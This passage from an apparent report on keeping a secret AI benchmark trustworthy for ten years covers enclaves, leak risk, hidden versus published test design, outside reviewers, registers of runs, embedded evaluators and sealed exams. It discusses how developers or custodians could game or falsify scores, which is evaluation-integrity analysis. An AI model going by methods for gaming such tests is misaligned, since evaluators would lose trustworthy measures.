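The paper's summary says the enclave cost 21.7 times as much as a GPU, but its table gives that ratio for the ordinary processor without an enclave. The enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. Even so, a small custodian might care more about the delay than the money. If the model wrote 2,000 tokens for each of the institute's 250 items, the test would cost only $29 but take three days. Schnabl and colleagues expect a GPU to reduce the overhead to as little as five times, and the measurements in *TRUCE* suggest it could be far lower.

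Compression causes a more serious problem. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the full model on a GPU, partly because of the compression and partly because it could process less text at once. A certificate that the small model came from the large one doesn't show that they would score the same, so if customers use the full model, the institute should test that one.

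Schnabl and colleagues also suggest running the test separately on enclaves from several makers, so that readers can choose which enclave to trust. This makes a false result harder to produce but a leak more likely. Suppose each of three enclaves independently has a 5% chance of being broken. An attacker would have a 1 in 8,000 chance of faking all three results, but the chance that at least one enclave leaked the items would be about 14%. A custodian with a ten-year secret should use one enclave that it has checked carefully.

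| Method | What both sides have to trust | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral third party | Its honesty and security | No extra computing |
| Enclave with a GPU | The chipmakers, whoever controls the building, and any code they cannot inspect | 1% more time for Llama-2-7B |
| Enclave without a GPU | Amazon, which supplied both the hardware and the cloud in the prototype | About 48 times the price of an unprotected GPU |
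| Cryptography | The mathematics and, in the fastest systems, each other's faithful use of the program | About 230 times as long for Llama-2-7B |

### Ten years of enclaves

With a sound enclave, the institute could test dozens of closed models and still keep its test set private, but the risk of a leak in each run would have to be very low. If it tested 12 models a year and each run had a 1% chance of leaking the items, the chance of a leak within ten years would be 70%. If the risk per run were 0.1%, the chance would be 11%. Until the physical attacks can be prevented, the institute should keep its reserve set out of enclaves that a model's owner controls.

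Enclaves could also solve some older problems. A closed model could check the institute's answer key for errors inside an enclave, without the model's owner seeing the key. Rajore and colleagues point out that an enclave can check the items against a published commitment directly, so the institute would not need a zero-knowledge proof. If the institute recorded the hash of a closed model's weights in 2027, the owner could load the same model in 2036 and prove that the weights had not changed. The institute could then run the old model on new items, provided that the owner had kept the weights and was willing to help.

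The hardware will not last as long as the test. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that Intel is dropping SGX, one of its two enclave technologies, and adding quantum-resistant encryption to the other. The institute would probably have to move to new hardware more than once, and read and approve new code each time.

Old attestations lose value if someone later extracts the key that signed them, because that person could then forge a report dated 2027. The institute should have each attestation timestamped on receipt, as it does with its commitments. It also has to protect the encrypted items on their way to the enclave, as it does questions sent to an API. The prototype by Schnabl and colleagues used a 256-bit elliptic curve for this. Valsorda suspects that such curves are no longer safe, but Schnabl and colleagues say a real system could use a newer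 method.

An enclave does not reduce adaptive overfitting. A developer learns as much from a score produced in an enclave as from any other score, so the institute still needs its budget of 20 scores per developer. If secure testing became cheap, developers would probably ask for more scores.

People still have to do much of the work. A program can mark the accounts test, but AVERI's staff had to judge the replies to the AILuminate prompts. If a model refused to answer half the pages, someone at the institute would have to find out whether the prompt, the software or the model caused the refusals, without showing the pages to the engineers who know the model best. Bucknall and colleagues quote Anthropic staff who said after an outside audit that they could have helped the auditors find more problems if they had known more about the method. The mock items in the fourth step would let engineers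 give some of that help in advance.

Trask and colleagues say that legal agreements and code review now delay these evaluations more than computing does. The agreements are voluntary, and Bucknall and colleagues note that a model owner who dislikes an evaluator's terms can refuse them without penalty. Better enclaves would not change that. A law requiring outside tests would give evaluators more power, but Bucknall and colleagues warn that a badly written one could make the models less secure.

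## What else lets outsiders trust a score on items they cannot see?

A commitment can show that the institute's pages have not changed, and an enclave can show which software produced a score. Neither shows that the pages are a good test of accounting, or that the institute published every result it obtained. To judge those two things, outsiders depend on what the institute publishes and on whom it gives access.

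### Hide the questions, publish the design

Truong and colleagues argue that custodians should hide a test's content and publish its design. The content is the questions, the answer key and the rules for turning answers into a score. The design is what the test should measure, plus the evidence that its scores measure it. The argument has four steps:

1. Developers train on public questions, deliberately or not, so scores on those questions stop measuring ability. GPT-4, for example, solved ten out of ten older problems from a programming contest site and none of ten recent ones.
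2. Hiding the questions makes it less worthwhile to prepare for the test instead of improving the model.
3. If the custodian hides the design too, nobody can tell whether a test of "general intelligence" mostly measures coding, or whether the custodian shaped it to suit a client.
4. A custodian can hide the content without hiding the design, and so get most of the benefit of both.

The marking rule doesn't fit this division neatly. Truong and colleagues count it as content, but they also want custodians to publish their scoring criteria. For the accounts test, the institute loses nothing by announcing that the right line earns a point. But if human judges marked essays, developers could learn from a published marking guide which phrases to train for.

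The fourth step is the weakest, because a public design helps developers make near-copies. The institute still has to disclose that each page has one wrong line, because readers can't use a score without knowing what the test contains.

### What the theory supports

The second step rests on economic models in which an evaluator sets the rules and a developer then decides where to put its effort. Truong and colleagues cite one by Ederer, Holden and Meyer, in which the evaluator announces that it will choose at random between two ways of weighting the results.

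Suppose a developer can spend a month on invoices and score 80% on invoices and 40% on payroll, or split the month and score 60% on both. If it knows that only invoices will count, it will work on invoices. If a coin toss will later decide which subject counts, both plans average 60%, but only splitting the month guarantees that score. A developer that dislikes risk will therefore work on both, but a company that profits only from first place might prefer to gamble.

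In other models, secrecy can backfire. In one, hiding the rule makes the evaluation less accurate (the "price of opacity") because the evaluator doesn't know what developers believe about the rule. In another, people who share information can work out a hidden rule together, which gives an advantage to those with better-informed partners.

The theory also fits a ten-year test poorly. Braverman and Garg prove that an evaluator needs some randomness to get the best balance between accuracy and effort wasted on gaming. Truong and colleagues apply this to hidden tests whose questions change, so the same model might score differently the second time. The institute's 150 anchors stay the same, and a developer learns more about them from every score. The theory therefore supports replacing hidden items more than it supports keeping them.

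Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, also conclude that custodians should protect the items and publish the procedures. Their model assumes that an item's power to separate AI systems falls in proportion to its exposure, so a half-exposed item is half as useful, but they did not measure this.

### Everything open, or everything secret

Truong and colleagues answer two rival views. One is full openness, whose supporters say that any hidden part of a test can conceal bias and favors whoever has privileged access. They would deal with contamination by constantly adding new questions. OpenAI tried something similar in 2023 with Evals, a public collection of tests that anyone could add to, and gave GPT-4 access to people who contributed good ones. This approach is good at finding many kinds of failure but not at keeping scores comparable for ten years.

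Supporters of full secrecy say that any disclosure encourages gaming, and that protecting the score matters more than letting others reproduce it. That could make sense for a company choosing a model for its own use, since it trusts its own testing. A public score is useful only if readers believe it, and a secret design gives them no reason to. Truong and colleagues call their position a pragmatic middle path, but they don't measure how much gaming a public design causes.

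### Samples, studies and statistics

The institute's five sample pages show readers what an item looks like. They are poor evidence about the other 300, because the institute picked them and deliberately made them unlike the hidden ones. Only a random draw, as in the audit by lottery, would prevent the institute from choosing its best work to show.

A validity study gives better evidence of what the scores mean. The College Board publishes studies of how well SAT scores predict college grades for different groups of students. The institute could give models real company accounts in which auditors have already found the errors, and check whether models with higher test scores find more of them. With 12 models, the estimate would be imprecise. An observed correlation of 0.6 would have a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.87.

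A dishonest institute could run several such studies and publish only the one that worked, and a careless one could keep citing a first-year study after replacing 100 of the items. Still, many test makers publish less than this. *BenchMarker* (2026) surveyed 39 papers that introduced multiple-choice tests for AI and found that 23% reported no quality control.

The institute could also publish statistics for each item, such as the share of models that got it right. If weak models get an item right and strong ones get it wrong, the answer key may be wrong. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes several ways to choose items for review from such patterns, and notes that a flagged item isn't necessarily defective. The institute should list the figures in random order without labels, so that a developer can't match them to items it has recorded.

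Invented statistics would look as plausible as real ones. Even real statistics can make a question with a wrong answer key look like a hard question, as happened with FrontierMath.

Outsiders can check the questions and the marking for themselves once the institute releases retired items. But it releases the first 100 only in the fifth year, after readers have relied on the scores for four years.

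### Letting outsiders read the items

Experts who sign a confidentiality agreement can check items that are still in use. They should solve the items on each page before they see the answer key. Corrections from such a review can change how models rank as well as their average score. *LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) cites a corrected version of GSM8K, the school mathematics test, on which Llama 405B made eight times as many errors as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The two models had made the same number of errors on the original.

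A dishonest institute could choose friendly reviewers or show them only its best pages, so the reviewers should come from several organisations and pick the pages at random. Each reviewer also adds a way for the items to leak. METR (2026) reports that attackers stole one of its API keys in March and probed its systems in May, trying to reach internal data through a connection it had accidentally exposed. METR believes they got nothing sensitive and calls both incidents near-misses. The institute's reviewers should work in its office and take nothing home.

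Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking is Broken*, propose a platform called PeerBench that would make outside review routine. At least three reviewers see random parts of each hidden test as images and rate it from −1 to 2. The platform then calculates how much the test counts:

weight = 0.7 × average rating + 0.3 × writer's reputation (at most 2)

A negative result counts as zero, but a test that reviewers rate at −0.5 still gets a weight of 0.25 if its writer has the highest reputation. PeerBench also scores reviewers by how closely their ratings match the consensus. This penalises careless reviewers, but also an expert who is the only one to notice an error.

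### What ARC Prize's panel can and cannot notice

An academic panel of three professors, from New York University, the Santa Fe Institute and Columbia, reviews the ARC Prize Foundation's scoring method, data security and publication standards. The professors also advise the foundation's board when it suspects a developer of cheating. The panel "does not review every individual test result", according to the foundation's policy.

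The panel could therefore object to a bad rule, but it might never learn that someone had broken the rules. For example, its ordinary work would not reveal that an employee had published a false score. The policy also does not require the panel to publish its opinions.

The foundation also publishes its testing code and, for the public tasks, each model's answers and scores. Anyone can repeat those runs to check the software, but this doesn't verify the semi-private score.

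Each year, the accounts institute's own panel could pick three of the 12 runs at random and mark their stored answers again. The panel would have a 25% chance of catching a single false score. If the institute falsified one score every year, the panel would have a 94% chance of catching at least one within ten years.

### A second custodian

Because the design is public, another organisation can write its own 250 pages with different accountants and test the same models. The two custodians would then mislead readers in the same way only if both suffered the same leak or told the same lie.

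The second set might be harder, so readers should compare each model's drop in score from the first set to the second with the average drop. Suppose 11 models score about 3 points lower on the second set and one scores 15 points lower. Chance could explain an extra drop of up to about 7 points, but this model's extra drop is 12. Its developer has probably trained on the first set or on close copies of it. The comparison would not reveal this if every developer had done it, because no model would stand out.

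The second set would cost about $1 million at $4,000 an item. Some of that would be wasted if both custodians bought pages from the same vendor or depended on the same donor. Both would also have to send their questions to the same developers' servers. If the two tests disagreed about every model, readers would know something was wrong but not which test to believe.

### A register of every run

The institute could show that it has left no results out by publishing a numbered entry before each run, giving the date, model version, set of items and settings. After the run, it would add the score or explain why there is none. Cruz and Aji suggest also recording the number of timeouts, any exclusions and, where possible, a hash of the model.

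The institute could withhold an unreleased model's name for a year. Readers would still see that a run took place, even if the developer abandoned the model. ARC Prize's 30-day deadline does not cover abandoned models, although the foundation promises to say when it omits a reasoning level and why.

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists METR's assessments and marks each one as a partnership or as having no company involvement, so readers can see where a company could have influenced the work. A register made in advance would also show assessments that were never published.

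A dishonest institute could run a model five times and register only the best run, and the developer would have no reason to complain. But each run normally generates a bill for computing or API use, so the panel could compare the bills with the register. If the developer provided free access, the panel would need the developer's usage records instead.

### Who may publish what

Reviewers can reassure the public only if they are free to report what they find. The case of the evaluators who began working inside AI companies in late 2026 shows how much that freedom depends on the contract. Those companies hold the secrets, as the institute would with its own reviewers.

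In October 2026 Anthropic gave METR staff access similar to an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that the staff could publish their conclusions without a company veto. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) the following month. METR shared its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

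A committee of British MPs asked about the redactions. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) refused on the company's behalf to give the committee the redacted material, because it could help other AI developers. White accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard for others to verify.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced similar pilots in November with four organisations. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, give the terms for two of them:

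| Evaluator | What the company may redact | What the evaluator may say about it |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Any non-public information | That Anthropic made redactions, and whether findings depended on them |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavorable | How the redactions affect its conclusions |

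Without the right in the last column, readers could not tell a complete report from one missing its best evidence. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right "meta-transparency" and describes it as an essential part of the agreement.

OpenAI set other limits. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends. Apollo Research cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) calls the program much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

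Some critics want transparent evidence as well as better contracts. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the field cannot develop safety standards if it must rely on opaque judgment. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) defends showing some evidence only to evaluators, saying it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive.

Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access and that METR's staff are too close to the people they assess. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but it has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees. The right to publish doesn't answer this objection, because reviewers may still be reluctant to offend friends or lose access.

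The accounts institute has an easier problem than Anthropic because its reviewers can usually state a finding without revealing a secret. A developer who reads that "nine of the 45 pages had a wrong answer in the key" learns almost nothing about the questions. The contract should let the institute remove the text of items and anything that would help someone reconstruct them, but not the number of faulty pages, the reviewers' opinion or any statement that something was removed.

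### The sealed exam

Cruz and Aji propose avoiding long-term secrecy altogether. Their "LLM Olympiad" would work like this:

1. The organisers publish the rules and ask outside experts for problems, without announcing what kinds of task they will use.
2. A small committee chooses the problems, seals them and publishes a hash of the encrypted file.
3. Developers submit a model, or commit to one version of a model behind an API, before anyone outside the committee sees the problems.
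4. The organisers run every entry with the same software and settings.
5. They publish the results, and then the problems and the scoring code.

The first round would take about four to five months and use 1,000 to 5,000 questions across five to ten kinds of task. Nobody has run it yet, although First Proof's second batch also used secret problems only once.

This solves several of the institute's problems. It no longer matters much if a developer keeps the questions, because they become public within weeks. Outsiders can check every answer while the results are still news. Unlike a hidden set with a public design, this method also makes near-copies harder to prepare, because the kinds of task are hidden.

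Closed models remain the weak point because a developer could read the questions as they arrived and secretly pass them to a stronger model or to human experts. Cruz and Aji admit that a promise to keep one version fixed cannot reveal this, and would report closed models separately as having lower assurance. They suggest an evaluation period of one to two weeks, though a few hours would leave less time to cheat.

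For the institute, the main costs are the new questions and the loss of a continuous record. Suppose it wrote 300 new pages every year, instead of 300 at the start and 100 in the fifth year:

| | A sealed exam every year | One test kept secret for ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Pages to write | 3,000 | 400 |
| Cost at $4,000 a page | $12 million | $1.6 million |
| When outsiders can check the pages | Within weeks | From the fifth year |
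| How to compare 2026 with 2036 | Run old models on the new exams | Use the anchors |

The difference in total cost would be smaller, because a secret test also needs guards, reviewers and escrow. Cruz and Aji hope that experts will contribute problems for public recognition, and some of their example tasks use text that software can generate cheaply. But Esposito and Zhang expect the cost of useful questions to rise faster and faster as models improve, since fewer experts can write them. Whoever runs a yearly exam would have to pay those higher prices each year.

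The institute could preserve a rougher form of the record by linking each exam to the next through its stored open-weight models, but each link adds some error. If each were off by about 2 points in a random direction, the nine links from 2026 to 2035 would together be off by about 6 points (2 × √9). The anchors need no links as long as they stay secret.

Another advantage of secret questions written in 2026 is that nobody could have chosen them to make a particular model of 2036 look bad. Wohnig and colleagues point out that someone who writes a test after seeing a model can choose questions that favor or handicap it. They criticise Humanity's Last Exam for keeping only questions that five chosen models had failed, which made those five look worse than later models.

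By their account, the fairest test is one that its makers wrote before the models existed, gave to every model at the same time and never used again. The institute's 50 reserve pages could meet all three conditions. In the tenth year, the institute could freeze the entries, run every current model on the reserve in one day and then publish the pages. Until then, it could hold a sealed exam of 30 fresh pages each year for about $120,000. Thirty pages would measure any one model imprecisely, with a standard error of 7.3 points for a model that gets 80% correct, but they would let outsiders judge the accountants' recent work without waiting for the fifth year.
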